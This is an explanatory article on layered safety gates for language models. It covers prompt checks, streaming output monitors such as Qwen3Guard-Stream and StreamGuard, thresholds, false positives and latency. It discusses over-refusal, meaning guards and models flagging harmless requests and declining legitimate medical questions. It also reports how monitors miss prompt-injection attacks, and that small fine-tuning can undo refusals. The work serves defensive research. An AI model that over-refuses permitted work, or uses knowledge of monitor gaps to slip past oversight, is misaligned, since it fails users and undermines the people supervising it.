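# Layered safety gates for language models: checks before, during and after generation, one merged verdict, and a record of every request

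## What a layered safety gate does with a request

A layered safety gate is software around a large language model that decides, for each request, whether the user gets the model's answer. It runs several checks, each of which examines the prompt or the answer and returns a result. A rule merges these results into one verdict, and the gate acts on it, for example by delivering the answer, withholding it or cutting it off partway. Vendors usually call these checks guardrails or content filters, and Microsoft and Amazon build them into their cloud platforms.

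A language model writes its answer one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, often a whole word, sometimes a fragment or a punctuation mark. The model picks each token based on the prompt and everything it has written so far, and continues until it produces a stop signal or hits a length limit. The service can hold the tokens until the answer is complete or stream them to the user as the model produces them. *The Challenge of Logging Azure OpenAI Stream Completions* (2023), a post on the personal blog Journey of the Geek, gives the usual reason for streaming, which is that people who see text appear know the website is working. It also notes that streamed answers are hard to moderate because each message carries only a piece of the answer.

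### From the prompt to the record

Microsoft's *Content filtering*, a documentation page for its Azure OpenAI service, shows the traffic of a real, ordinary request, with time stamps from August 2023. The user asked "What is color?" with streaming switched on.

Before sending any of the answer, the service returned the result of the prompt check, which rated the question "safe" for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. It then began sending the answer, with the tokens "Color", " is" and " a" in separate messages. A later message contained no text, only check results for characters 44 to 198, counted from the start of the prompt. More tokens followed, then a message reporting that the model had stopped normally. After that, the service sent a final set of check results, which ran up to character 571 and again rated everything safe.

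The user had the whole answer before the gate finished checking it. Microsoft documents this as an optional, asynchronous mode. By default, the service collects a chunk of text and checks it before releasing it.

The question about color raised no flags, so its trace doesn't show what happens when a check flags something. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes those cases for Amazon's cloud. If the input check flags the prompt, the service discards the model's inference and returns a preset message to the application. If the prompt passes, the service checks the response too. Depending on the configuration, it replaces a flagged response with a preset message or masks the sensitive details. A response that passes goes out unchanged. The customer pays only for the check when the gate blocks a prompt, but also pays for generating the response when the gate blocks it at that later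 stage.

If several checks have run, the gate must merge their results into a single verdict before it acts. It should then leave a request record, which is a log entry or linked set of entries showing what the gate received, decided and did. LiteLLM's *Guardrails*, part of the documentation for a gateway to models from many providers, includes a sample entry. The entry lists the check's name, the stage at which it ran, its status, and start and end times about 0.2 milliseconds apart. This shows that the check ran but is not enough to explain a disputed verdict.

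Requests to agents, which are models that can operate other software, can be checked at more points. Newer documentation from Microsoft lists four: the user's input, the agent's proposed call to a tool, the tool's response, and the final output. The checks on tool calls and tool responses were still in preview. Checking the proposed call is useful because a call that fails the check never executes, as TrueFoundry, another gateway vendor, points out.

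### Scores, thresholds and mistakes

Most checks are classifiers, programs that sort content into categories such as "violence" or "personal data". A classifier usually returns a score, often between 0 and 1, rather than a yes or no. The operator sets a threshold, and the check flags content that scores at or above it. One of LiteLLM's sample configurations sets a minimum score of 0.8 for credit card numbers and 0.6 for email addresses, so at a score of 0.7 the gate counts a detected email address but ignores a detected card number.

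Microsoft's filters use four severity levels (safe, low, medium and high) where other products use a decimal, but in both cases a lower threshold makes a stricter check. The *Content filtering* page accordingly describes filtering everything from "low" upwards as the strictest setting. The newer Microsoft overview labels that same setting "least restrictive" and the one that flags only the worst content "most restrictive", which looks like a mistake. For anyone configuring a gate from the overview, the description of what each level flags is a safer guide than the labels.

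The check will make two kinds of mistake at any threshold. A false positive is harmless content that it flags, and a false negative is harmful content that it misses. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives, and this trade is worse when harmful content is rare. In an invented example, a service handles a million requests a day, 100 of them harmful. A check that catches 95 of those and wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless requests will flag about 1,095 requests a day, about 1,000 of them harmless. The flag rate, the share of all traffic that the check flags, is only 0.11%, but more than nine in ten flags are mistakes.

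What counts as a mistake also depends on the policy behind the check. In an example from LiteLLM's documentation, a user writes "hi my email is" followed by an address, and the check blocks the message because it contains personal data. That block is correct for a company that wants no personal data to reach an outside model, but it is a false positive on a help desk that has just asked the customer for an email address.

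### What each check has to go on

The prompt check runs with the least evidence. It has the user's request, which often gives a fair indication of what the user wants, but no answer exists yet, so it cannot establish whether the model would comply, decline or misunderstand. It also does not always have the whole conversation. Writer, a company that sells AI agents to businesses, states that the checks in its no-code chat apps evaluate only the last message, and Microsoft's content categories likewise apply to the latest user message. A follow-up such as "and how much of it?" means little without the earlier messages. The prompt check's advantage is its timing. If it finishes before the model starts, a blocked request uses no compute for generation and the user reads nothing harmful.

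A second trace on Microsoft's page shows that checking the prompt alone may not be enough. The user asked for the lyrics to "Hey Jude". The prompt check reasonably rated the request safe in all four categories, and the model began to recite. A different filter, which compares output with known texts such as song lyrics, then stopped it, reporting a match from character 65 to character 1,056. This trace also comes from the asynchronous mode, in which results refer to text already sent, so the user had received up to 991 characters of checked text by the time the stop signal came. Microsoft promises that signal within about 1,000 characters of the offending content.

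A streaming monitor scores the answer as the model generates its tokens. Unlike the prompt check, it can examine actual output, and it can still stop the rest of the answer. However, it has to judge unfinished text. A paragraph that explains how a telephone scam works may turn, two sentences later, into advice for the people the scam targets. Stopping early will cut off some answers like this, but waiting for more text lets the model generate more of a harmful answer, which may reach the user before the monitor stops it. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two ways to deliver the answer. The service either scans each chunk before sending it, which adds delay, or sends chunks immediately and blocks later ones if the scan finds something.

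The final check runs on the finished answer, including the turn that the streaming monitor had to wait for. Whether it also gets the user's question depends on the designer. LiteLLM describes its check after the model call as running on input and output together, whereas Writer's reads only the output, and an answer such as "Yes, that dose is fine" is hard to judge without the question. By the time the final check runs, the service has generated the whole answer, and if it streamed the text without holding it back, the user has read it. LiteLLM's *Custom Guardrail* says that a customer-written check that runs on a streamed answer after the call can inspect and log the response but cannot block it, because every chunk has already gone out. Some of LiteLLM's built-in checks hold the text until it passes.

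### The gate and the model's own refusals

Developers also train models to refuse some requests themselves, for instance by fine-tuning on examples of refusals or by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, treats this training as one type of safeguard and detection around the model as another.

A model trained to refuse some requests does so in ordinary text, such as "I can't help with that", and the service normally reports this as a completed answer. A block by the gate comes from separate software and is reported differently. In Microsoft's service, a blocked prompt produces an error, and an answer that the filter cuts off is labelled "content_filter" instead of the normal "stop". Tests of a gate need to distinguish blocks from refusals. If a test counts only the harmful answers that reached the user, a poor gate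 can look good because the model itself refused the harmful requests.

A model's trained refusals and the gate also fail in different ways. The Frontier Model Forum notes that further training on sometimes just dozens of harmful examples can undo a model's refusals. A classifier that runs as a separate program does not change when the model's weights change, and an operator can move its threshold without retraining anything. Probes, small classifiers that read the protected model's internal activations, are also part of the gate, but they depend on that model, and developers generally have to retrain them for each new version. Both the model and the gate can be too cautious and decline legitimate medical questions.

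### Two meanings of "during the call"

Product documentation often groups checks by whether they run before, during or after the call to the model. "During" has two meanings, and confusing them can leave a gap in the gate's checks.

In LiteLLM's documentation, a `during_call` check reads the user's input just as an ordinary prompt check does, but it runs in parallel with the model, and the service holds the response until the check is done. Writer uses "during-call" in the same sense. Running the check in parallel shortens the user's wait. If the check takes *c* seconds and the model needs *g* seconds to produce its first token, the user waits *c* + *g* when the check runs first, but only the longer of the two when they run in parallel. With a check of 0.3 seconds and a model that needs 0.5, the wait falls from 0.8 seconds to 0.5. However, LiteLLM warns that a parallel check can block a request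 but cannot reliably edit it, since the prompt may have been sent to the model before the edits are made. The operator may also have to discard work the model has already started. At TrueFoundry, for example, a failed input check cancels the model request in progress.

"During" can also refer to checks on the output. Microsoft writes that in asynchronous mode its filter results come back continuously "during the stream", and those results concern the answer's tokens. Amazon's phrase "during the inference call" is broader and covers checks on both the input and the response. Official documentation therefore supports both meanings, but when LiteLLM and Writer use "during" to name a configurable mode for model calls, they mean the parallel prompt check. LiteLLM also has a hook that processes output chunks as they arrive, but files it under `post_call`, "after the call".

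A guide to LiteLLM on the documentation host Mintlify, of uncertain authorship, describes `during_call` as real-time monitoring of streamed responses, but the company's own pages contradict this. An operator who turns on `during_call` expecting it to monitor the stream will check the prompt but not the answer. For calls from a model to outside tools, LiteLLM's *MCP Guardrails* does describe the corresponding mode as "real-time monitoring and intervention". It is therefore safer to find out which text a check receives than to rely on its label.

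### From two filters to monitored generation

The older design uses two separate filters, one for prompts and one for answers. Microsoft's page still shows sample responses from May 2022 in which a filter has removed an answer, and Microsoft lets customers set the severity level for each filter separately. By August 2023, as the question about color shows, the output filter could run repeatedly over an answer while the user was already reading it. The Frontier Model Forum lists Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers among custom-trained classifiers, which can check a response as the model generates it, and describes probes as a less resource-intensive way to monitor the model as it runs. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that in 2026 OpenAI was expanding token-level monitoring of its models' reasoning with classifiers that read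 activations, apparently for models under development inside the company and not for customers' traffic. Cloudera's *Comprehensive Guardrail run sequence* still follows the two-sided design, with ten steps in a fixed order that include five checks before the model runs, four after it, and none while it writes.

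## Checking the prompt before the model answers

Every design since the two-filter gate has kept the prompt check. What the check can catch depends first on how much of the request the gate passes to it.

### What goes in and what comes out

A request often includes more than the user's latest message. It may also carry earlier conversation, uploaded files, text retrieved from a document store, and account details. Any of these can change the right verdict. "Export the customer list" is a routine request from an administrator but would be alarming if it came from a visitor. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate at Uber for agents whose application can attach the user's state and session details to each request. Qwen3Guard-Gen, presented in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Alibaba's Qwen team, 2025), judges the latest message in the context of the dialogue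 so far, whereas Writer's checks receive only the last message.

In *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*, Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) built a gate for chatbots that look up documents before they answer. The prompt check runs before the lookup, so it cannot catch an instruction planted in a document. The team added a separate scanner for retrieved passages, which takes a median of 9.7 milliseconds. Their checks also examine each turn of a conversation separately, and five of the 32 attacks that got through the whole gate were spread over several turns.

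The check may return a category, a severity, a score or some combination of them. Qwen3Guard-Gen writes a short verdict with one of three severity levels (safe, controversial or unsafe) and, for content that isn't safe, a category such as violence or self-harm. One of its nine categories, for attempts to override the model's instructions, applies only to prompts. GLiGuard, a small classifier developed at Fastino Labs (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, *GLiGuard*, 2026), computes a logit for each harm category, a raw score that it then converts into a probability. Its threshold is 50%, which corresponds to a logit of zero. An operator can move such a threshold in small steps, but Qwen3Guard-Gen's three levels allow only two settings, flagging "unsafe" alone or flagging "controversial" as well.

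### Rules, classifiers and written policies

Fixed rules are the fastest way to check a prompt. A program compares the text with a list of phrases and patterns, and if one matches, the operator can identify the exact rule that caused the block. In the gate that Ahmed and colleagues tested, the rule check took a median of 2.1 milliseconds, against 18.4 for the trained classifier that ran after it. But rules match wording, so they miss harmful requests worded in ways nobody anticipated, and they can flag a security trainer who quotes a known attack to ask about it. When the rules and classifier together were the only defence, 44.2% of attacks still succeeded, down from 71.4% with no defence, and the check wrongly blocked 5.1% of harmless queries.

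A classifier trained on labelled examples can recognise a harmful request worded in a way it hasn't seen before. The smallest classifiers turn the prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and run a simple statistical model on those numbers. In *Reflex-Guard* (2026), one such check took a median of 41 milliseconds, and most of the computation went into producing the embedding.

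Guard models are larger, since they are language models that developers have trained to classify prompts and answers. Most generate their verdict as text, one token at a time, and the length of that text can affect latency more than the size of the model. On short inputs, Zaratiana and colleagues measured 85 milliseconds for ShieldGemma, which has 27 billion parameters but generates a single "yes" or "no". Qwen3Guard-Gen with 4 billion parameters took 421 milliseconds because it generates a structured verdict. GLiGuard took 26 milliseconds because it scores all its labels in one pass and generates no text.

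Trained classifiers tend to react to alarming words even when the request is innocent. In *COGNIT-Guard* (2026), a classifier not tuned for the task flagged 85 of 238 harmless questions about compliance. Its risk scores stayed high even when the wording made clear that the user only wanted information. After tuning, false positives fell to one. The Qwen team tried to prevent this problem by training on pairs of similarly worded prompts, one harmful and one innocent, such as "How to make a cake". Zaratiana and colleagues still list harmless uses of trigger words among the things GLiGuard needs to handle better.

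The remaining type is a general language model that receives a written policy along with each prompt. The policy can list what an agent is for (an allowlist), what it should refuse (a blocklist), or both. The operator can change what the model blocks by editing the policy instead of retraining the model. Uber chose this design after its fine-tuned classifier did worse on agents missing from its training data.

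Pal and colleagues tested these options on messages to and from four fictional assistants, including one for banking and one for travel. With only a general description of the assistant, the model caught 57.3% of messages outside the assistant's job. Adding an allowlist raised this to 83.3%, and revising the allowlist once raised it to 93.5%, while false positives stayed at just under 4% of legitimate messages. A blocklist alone caught 14.5%, as expected, since nobody can list every topic outside an assistant's job. Adding the blocklist to the revised allowlist roughly doubled the false positives, to 8.2%. The test favours allowlists because the team based its labels on the same lists it gave the model.

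This check fails when its policy is vague or out of date. If an agent gains a new tool and nobody updates the policy, the check may block people who try to use it. The check also needs a fairly capable model. In Uber's trial on a real agent, the smallest candidate took 81 milliseconds but approved only 49% to 67% of legitimate requests. The model Uber deployed approved 99% to 100% and took a median of 95 milliseconds, within the target of under 100. To avoid turning away customers, Uber accepted that this model let through 15% of a general set of attacks, about twice as many as two of the other candidates.

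### Why the right label depends on the policy

Suppose a user asks how pickpockets choose their victims. The operator of a travel site would want its chatbot to answer, but the operator of a homework helper for young children might not. Qwen3Guard-Gen has a "controversial" class for prompts like this, where the verdict depends on context or on the operator's policy. Strict mode counts them as unsafe and loose mode as safe.

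To find controversial cases, the Qwen team split its training data into two halves. It trained two models on each half, one that leaned towards "unsafe" and one that leaned towards "safe", and used both to label the other half. The team labelled a case "controversial" when the two models disagreed.

The team reports its results as F1 scores, which combine two measures. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that really are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful prompts that the check flags. With precision *P* and recall *R*,

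F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. One guard in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) has a precision of 56.48% and a recall of 87.85% on the ToxicChat test set, which gives an F1 of 68.76. For every 100 harmful prompts, that guard catches about 88 and also flags about 68 harmless ones. F1 leaves out the harmless prompts that the guard correctly let through, so the operator can't calculate a false positive rate from it.

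On ToxicChat, which contains real conversations between users and a chatbot, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Gen has an F1 of 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On Aegis, another set of labelled prompts, its F1 is 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. The model gives the same verdicts in both modes, but strict mode counts "controversial" as unsafe and loose mode counts it as safe. The people who labelled ToxicChat were more permissive than those who labelled Aegis, so strict mode produces false positives on ToxicChat and loose mode produces false negatives on Aegis.

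This also affects the headline result. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives the 8B model an average of 90.0 on seven English prompt sets, but that figure uses whichever mode did better on each set. The average is 86.2 in strict mode alone and 86.3 in loose mode alone, slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard-Qwen-7B, an earlier guard. Picking the better mode is reasonable for an operator with one settled policy, who can try both on labelled examples of the service's own traffic, but less so for ranking guards against each other.

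### Accuracy and speed in 2026

*REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares its guard with others. The table gives each guard's average F1 on six sets of prompts and its time per input, with inputs processed eight at a time.

| Guard | F1 on prompts | Time (ms) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 68.8 | 29 |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 65.5 | 62 |
| WildGuard | 77.8 | 74 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B, strict | 76.5 | 64 |
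| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B, loose | 83.7 | 64 |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 81.0 | 792 |
| REALGUARD 8B | 82.8 | 57 |

GuardReasoner is slow because it writes out about 270 tokens of reasoning before it decides. Liu and colleagues trained a version of it that reasons in a few internal steps without writing them down. This version is about 14 times faster and slightly more accurate. If a reviewer later wants an explanation, a separate component can write one in about a quarter of a second.

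Loose mode beats strict mode by seven points here, although the two were level in the Qwen team's seven-set comparison. This is mostly because Liu and colleagues weight each test set by its size, and about 65% of their prompts come from ToxicChat and an OpenAI moderation set, both of which have permissive labels. An operator with a stricter policy could reasonably rank the guards differently. The choice of mode also matters in GLiGuard's results. Zaratiana and colleagues place their classifier one point behind Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B on prompts, but they use Qwen3Guard's strict-mode scores, and loose mode would have raised its score by 12.5 points on one of their five sets.

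The times transfer even less well from one test to another than the scores. Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B takes 64 milliseconds in this table, 153 in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), and between 423 and 486 in the tests by Zaratiana and colleagues. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* reports 14 milliseconds for its own model in one configuration and 33 in another, and warns against comparing absolute times from different benchmark runs. An operator can use the published figures to shortlist models but has to time the candidates on its own hardware.

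False positives also need a separate test. *Exstill* (2026) reports that two Qwen3Guard models and gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI's policy-reading guard, flagged between 17.8% and 29.2% of harmless test items. Llama Guard 4 flagged only 6.8%, but it was much worse at finding harmful content. Test sets probably contain more borderline material than ordinary traffic does, so the rates in daily use should be lower. Even at a tenth of Llama Guard 4's rate, a guard would wrongly flag about 6,800 of every million harmless requests. All of these comparisons come from developers who included a guard of their own.

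### Stop the prompt or judge the answer?

The Qwen team noticed that labels differ more between datasets for prompts than for answers, and suggested that the datasets' creators had different attitudes to risk. Some creators take a "prevent-at-source" approach and flag any prompt that might lead to harm. Others prefer "trust-but-verify" and let borderline prompts through, assuming the model will respond safely. Operators also have to choose between these two approaches when they check prompts.

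If a risky prompt is blocked, the model never works on it, so there is no harmful text for a later check to miss. Blocking the prompt early matters most for agents, which may send a message or move money before they produce a final answer. The prompt can also show intent that isn't apparent from the answer. For example, a list of someone's daily habits looks harmless unless the reader knows that the user asked for help following her home.

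The case for letting borderline prompts through is that worrying questions often get harmless answers. The model may refuse, give safety advice, or explain how a crime works as a newspaper would. Blocking these prompts turns away novelists and worried parents along with the few people who mean harm, and the operator never learns how the model would have answered.

Qwen3Guard-Gen's scores give this side some support. For the 8B model, switching between strict and loose mode changes F1 by more than 12 points on three of the seven English prompt sets. On the seven sets of answers, the change is under 2 points on six and 6.3 on the seventh. Verdicts on answers therefore seem to depend less on the operator's policy, but they aren't necessarily more accurate. The model averages 83.9 on answers and 90.0 on prompts, using the better mode for each set, although the test sets differ too much for a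 close comparison.

The prompt check should be stricter when an agent can act, or users can read the text as it appears, before the answer has been checked. If a chatbot holds its text until the check is done, answering a borderline prompt uses some computing but has little other downside, so judging the answer is the better policy. Clearly harmful prompts are worth stopping in either case, because the answer is unlikely to change the verdict.

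### Waiting for the check or running it alongside

Running the prompt check in parallel with the model shortens the user's wait, and average check times understate the time saved. The small classifier in *Reflex-Guard* takes a median of 41 milliseconds per check, but the slowest 1% of its checks take 326 milliseconds or more. The table shows how long a user would wait for the first token if the model always needed 300 milliseconds to produce it.

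| Prompt check | Check time (ms) | Wait if the check runs first (ms) | Wait if both run at once (ms) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Small classifier, median | 41 | 341 | 300 |
| Small classifier, 99th percentile | 326 | 626 | 326 |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 792 | 1,092 | 792 |

Running the prompt check and the model at the same time removes all of the delay from a typical check and most of it from a slow one. A guard that writes out its reasoning still delays every answer, because it takes longer than the model does.

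Starting the model before the gate has finished its check wastes work on requests that the gate then blocks. This hardly matters at the 0.11% flag rate in the earlier example, but a check that flagged a fifth of all traffic would waste 200,000 starts in every million. If the gate edits prompts, the model has to wait for it anyway. The gate that Ahmed and colleagues built, for example, can replace a suspicious passage with a placeholder.

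Waiting for the check matters more for agents because they can take actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email, whereas a chatbot's unread draft can be discarded. Pal and colleagues require the check to finish before the agent starts, which is why Uber set such a tight time limit. A gate could instead let the agent start planning and hold back its first action until the check is done. That should recover much of the lost time, provided that no action runs before then.

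### Using a suspicious prompt to tighten later checks

A prompt check can flag a doubtful request and still let it through to the model. Ahmed and colleagues trained a classifier with two thresholds. Prompts that score above the higher one are blocked. Prompts that score between the two go to the model with their score and a flag attached, and the final check can send the answer to a human reviewer because of that flag.

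The gate can also respond automatically, by lowering the threshold at which a later check flags the answer. In the earlier example of a million daily requests, 100 of them harmful, the prompt check flagged 95 harmful requests and about 1,000 harmless ones. Blocking them all would turn away about 1,000 innocent users. Suppose the gate instead passes the flagged requests to the model and checks the answers with an unusually low threshold, which catches 98% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. If the model complies with every request, the gate stops about 93 harmful answers and only about 100 harmless ones.

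Running the answer check at that threshold on all traffic would be impractical, because it would wrongly flag about 100,000 answers a day. It is practical here because the prompt check has already narrowed a million requests to about 1,100, roughly one in twelve of them harmful. The answer check applies only the ordinary threshold to answers to the five harmful requests that the prompt check missed.

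The calculation assumes the two checks make mistakes independently. If both react to the same alarming word, the answer check will wrongly flag far more than 10% of the harmless requests in this group, and much of the benefit disappears. The operator should measure the lower threshold's false positive rate on answers to flagged prompts, since the rate for ordinary traffic would be too low.

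## Classifiers that read the answer as it is written

A streaming monitor has to classify unfinished text, but in most of the labelled data for training one, a person or a model has read the whole answer and marked it harmful or harmless without recording where the harm begins. An answer about telephone scams may be harmful only because of its ninth sentence, while a monitor that has received three sentences has to decide whether those three are acceptable.

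### Why whole-answer labels are a poor fit

The simplest approach is to train an ordinary classifier on whole answers and run it again each time the answer grows. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, tested this with a classifier built on a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters. It wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless answers when it received them whole, and 36.8% at some point when it ran on the growing text. Running it on the growing text also raised the share of harmful answers it caught from 92.3% to 98.4%, but the average of its F1 scores for harmful and harmless answers fell from 92.8 to 78.6. Li and colleagues argue that such classifiers stop harmful answers late, but their figures mainly show a rise in false positives.

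One reason is that the classifier learned from complete texts and treats each fragment as another one. The number of verdicts matters too. A monitor that scores every token of a 300-token answer has 300 chances to make a mistake, and a single mistake can stop the answer. If each verdict on a harmless answer had an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong, the monitor would stop

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 26%

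of harmless answers. Real mistakes are not independent, because neighbouring fragments are almost identical, so the true figure would be lower. But a monitor clearly needs a much lower error rate per verdict than a check that runs once.

Developers can also cut the training answers into fragments and give each one the label of the whole answer. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, point out that "I" or "The" is then labelled harmful whenever it opens a harmful answer. They say Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers were trained on labels like these. The errors partly cancel over many examples because "The" also opens harmless answers, so the classifier learns roughly how often a given opening leads to a harmful answer. Each label is still a poor guide to whether its own fragment is harmful.

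### How Qwen3Guard-Stream finds the turning point

The Qwen team built Qwen3Guard-Stream to locate the token at which an answer becomes harmful. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes this monitor alongside Qwen3Guard-Gen, which classifies prompts and finished answers.

Qwen3Guard-Stream is a language model with two small classifiers, called heads, attached to its last layer. One head rates the user's prompt once, at the prompt's final token. The other rates the answer after every token. Both heads return one of three severity levels and a harm category, as Qwen3Guard-Gen does. Unlike a probe, Qwen3Guard-Stream works without access to the protected model's activations, because its heads use its own internal representation of the text.

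The monitor processes each token only once. Qwen3Guard-Gen can also check a growing answer, but it must reprocess the answer from the start at each check. For a 320-token answer checked every 32 tokens, that adds up to 1,760 tokens processed.

To train the answer head, the team needed a label for every token. It derived them from answers that already had a whole-answer label of "unsafe" or "controversial":

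1. Cut the answer off after a given token.
2. Have several language models continue the text many times, and have Qwen3Guard-Gen rate each completed answer.
3. Check whether at least 85% of the completed answers are unsafe or controversial. In pilot experiments, this threshold agreed well with human annotations.
4. Ask a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, whether the cut-off text is unsafe as it stands, and instruct it not to predict what comes next.

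The first token to pass both tests marks the boundary. Everything before it counts as safe, and the boundary token and everything after it receive the answer's original label.

Suppose a user asks for a script for a fraudulent call from "the bank", and the answer opens with "Of course. Here is a script you can use." Nearly every continuation will be harmful, so this opening passes the 85% test. But it contains nothing a fraudster could use yet, so the larger model should classify it as safe, and the boundary will fall slightly later, where the script begins. The team added the larger model as a judge because language models often continue a harmful exchange harmfully regardless of the last token.

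The procedure deliberately labels every sentence after the boundary unsafe, even harmless ones. In one annotated answer about self-harm, the second sentence is harmful, and the procedure would also label the fourth unsafe, though it gives ordinary safety advice. This does little damage if the monitor stops the answer at the first flag. A more serious weakness is that the labels depend on the verdicts of two other Qwen models, so the monitor can reproduce their mistakes.

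The monitor flags an answer only after it rates two consecutive tokens unsafe or controversial. If its mistakes were independent, as assumed above, this rule would cut false positives from 26% to about 0.03%. The real benefit is smaller, because a monitor that misjudges one token will often misjudge the next.

### Testing whether the flag comes at the right moment

The Qwen team asked people to mark the first sentence in which each answer became unsafe or controversial. It asked for a sentence because annotators often disagreed about the exact token, and it dropped answers with inconsistent annotations. In about 86% of the 813 remaining answers without reasoning text, the monitor's first flag fell inside the marked sentence.

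This result is weaker evidence than it appears. Kavumba and colleagues reused the 813 answers and note that the marked sentence is the first one in 91% of them. A monitor that flagged every answer at its second token would therefore have scored about 91%. All the answers are harmful, so the test does not penalise false positives. It also contains few answers that begin innocently and turn harmful later, which are the hardest to flag at the right point.

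Another 569 samples included the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. The monitor detected the harmful content within the first 128 tokens in about 66.8% of these samples, and in the rest it detected the content later or missed it. The Qwen team attributes this to the informal, unstructured style of reasoning text. A model may also describe a harmful option only to reject it. Slow detection matters less if the service hides the reasoning from users.

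The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* found that classifying an answer as it is written lowers F1 by about two points on average, compared with Qwen3Guard-Gen, which classifies the finished answer. For the 8-billion-parameter models on English answers, F1 falls from 83.9 to 81.1, using the better of strict and loose mode for each test set. The loss varies a good deal between test sets. It is very small on reasoning text but 4.8 points on XSTest, which includes harmless answers that share vocabulary with harmful ones. The smallest model loses about ten points on prompts in 40 languages, so the average is a poor guide for an operator with an international audience.

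### Counting harmful words

Li and colleagues' Streaming Content Monitor scores every token instead of looking for a boundary. It stops the answer once it has found a set number, *k*, of harmful tokens, which do not have to be consecutive.

For training, the team built FineHarm, a collection of about 29,000 prompts and answers with a label for every word. A language model first marked the harmful sentences. A program then labelled the nouns, verbs and adjectives in those sentences as harmful and words such as "of" as harmless. This method is crude, since it would label both "ladder" and "Tuesday" as harmful in a sentence of advice to burglars. The team had also tried having a strong language model pick out the harmful words, but judged the results unreliable.

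To give the token scores some sense of the whole answer, the team trained the monitor with an additional scorer that rates the finished text. Let *h* be the probability that the whole answer is harmful and *t* the highest score of any single token. Training adds the penalty

−log(1 − *h* + *ht*),

which is large when the answer as a whole looks harmful but none of its tokens do. If *h* is 0.9, for example, the penalty is 1.66 when *t* is 0.1 and only 0.09 when *t* is 0.9. After training, the team removes the whole-answer scorer, since it is no use on unfinished text.

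The 7-billion-parameter monitor reached an average F1 of 97.5 on answers still being written, compared with 78.6 for the classifier trained on whole answers. The monitors needed only the first 18% of the tokens on average, and they stopped about half of the harmful answers within the first 10%.

Operators can adjust the monitor's strictness by changing *k*. As *k* rose from 1 to 10, precision rose from about 0.84 to 0.98 and recall fell from about 0.99 to 0.91. Li and colleagues suggest a small *k* for children's services and a larger one for customer service, where false alarms annoy people.

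The monitor's score of 97.5 is not comparable with Qwen3Guard-Stream's 81.1, because its test and training answers came from the same collection. Before filtering, about two-fifths of the harmful answers in that collection came from a single model without the usual refusals, so the monitor may have partly learned to recognise that model's style.

### Forecasting where the answer is heading

Qwen3Guard-Stream's labels count a fragment as safe until the text itself is harmful, even if harmful text is likely to follow. StreamGuard, a monitor by Kavumba and colleagues, is instead designed to estimate how harmful the finished answer is likely to be.

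They also had language models continue each fragment, with four continuations from each of four models, and used a Qwen3Guard model to score the results between 0 and 1. With *M* continuations and a score *sₘ* for each completed answer, the fragment's label is simply the average:

*v* = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*_M) / *M*.

Suppose 10 of the 16 continuations are harmful and score 1, while the rest score 0. The label is the average, 0.625, and a monitor that predicted it exactly would exceed StreamGuard's default threshold of 0.5. The Qwen team's procedure would count the same fragment as safe, because fewer than 85% of its continuations are harmful. With 15 harmful continuations, the fragment would pass the 85% mark, but the judge could still rule that nothing harmful had appeared yet. StreamGuard should already give a high score to the fraudster's opening line, "Here is a script you can use".

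Forecast labels are also easier to reuse across models. Models split text into tokens differently, so a boundary at one model's fiftieth token may fall in the middle of another model's token. StreamGuard's labels apply to stretches of text, so the team could use labels made for Llama models to train monitors based on Gemma and Qwen. A 1-billion-parameter Gemma version had an average F1 of 81.3 on answers.

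The 8-billion-parameter StreamGuard averages 81.9 on six test sets of answers, against 80.4 for Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B in strict mode. StreamGuard leads by 4.6 points on SafeRLHF and trails by 1.7 on HarmBench. The 4B version of Qwen3Guard-Stream averages 81.0, less than a point behind StreamGuard. Qwen3Guard-Gen, which reads the whole answer, scores 83.6.

StreamGuard also did better on the 813 answers with marked sentences, flagging 92.6% by the end of the marked sentence and missing 4.9%. Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B flagged 89.9% in time and missed 7.9%. This measure favours forecasting because a flag raised before anything harmful appears still counts as in time. False alarms on harmless answers are therefore important too, and the two models had similar rates on XSTest, where StreamGuard wrongly flagged 4.5% of harmless answers and Qwen3Guard-Stream 4.6%.

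Labelling each fragment by its worst continuation instead of the average made StreamGuard's forecasts more aggressive. It flagged 95.1% of the harmful answers in time, but false positives rose to 6.8% and F1 fell to 79.0.

### Judging by the sentence

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, argue that single tokens carry too little meaning for stable verdicts. Their monitor checks the answer at the end of each sentence, and the service holds back new text until it passes. The monitoring program also splits sentences at commas, and the resulting pieces average about ten tokens.

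The training data mark the earliest harmful sentence in each harmful answer. Fragments that end before that sentence count as safe, and those that end shortly after it count as unsafe. SentGuard can also return "uncertain" for text that contains warning signs but no clear harm. The main streaming tests count "uncertain" as a flag, so they partly measure suspicion about text that may still turn out harmless.

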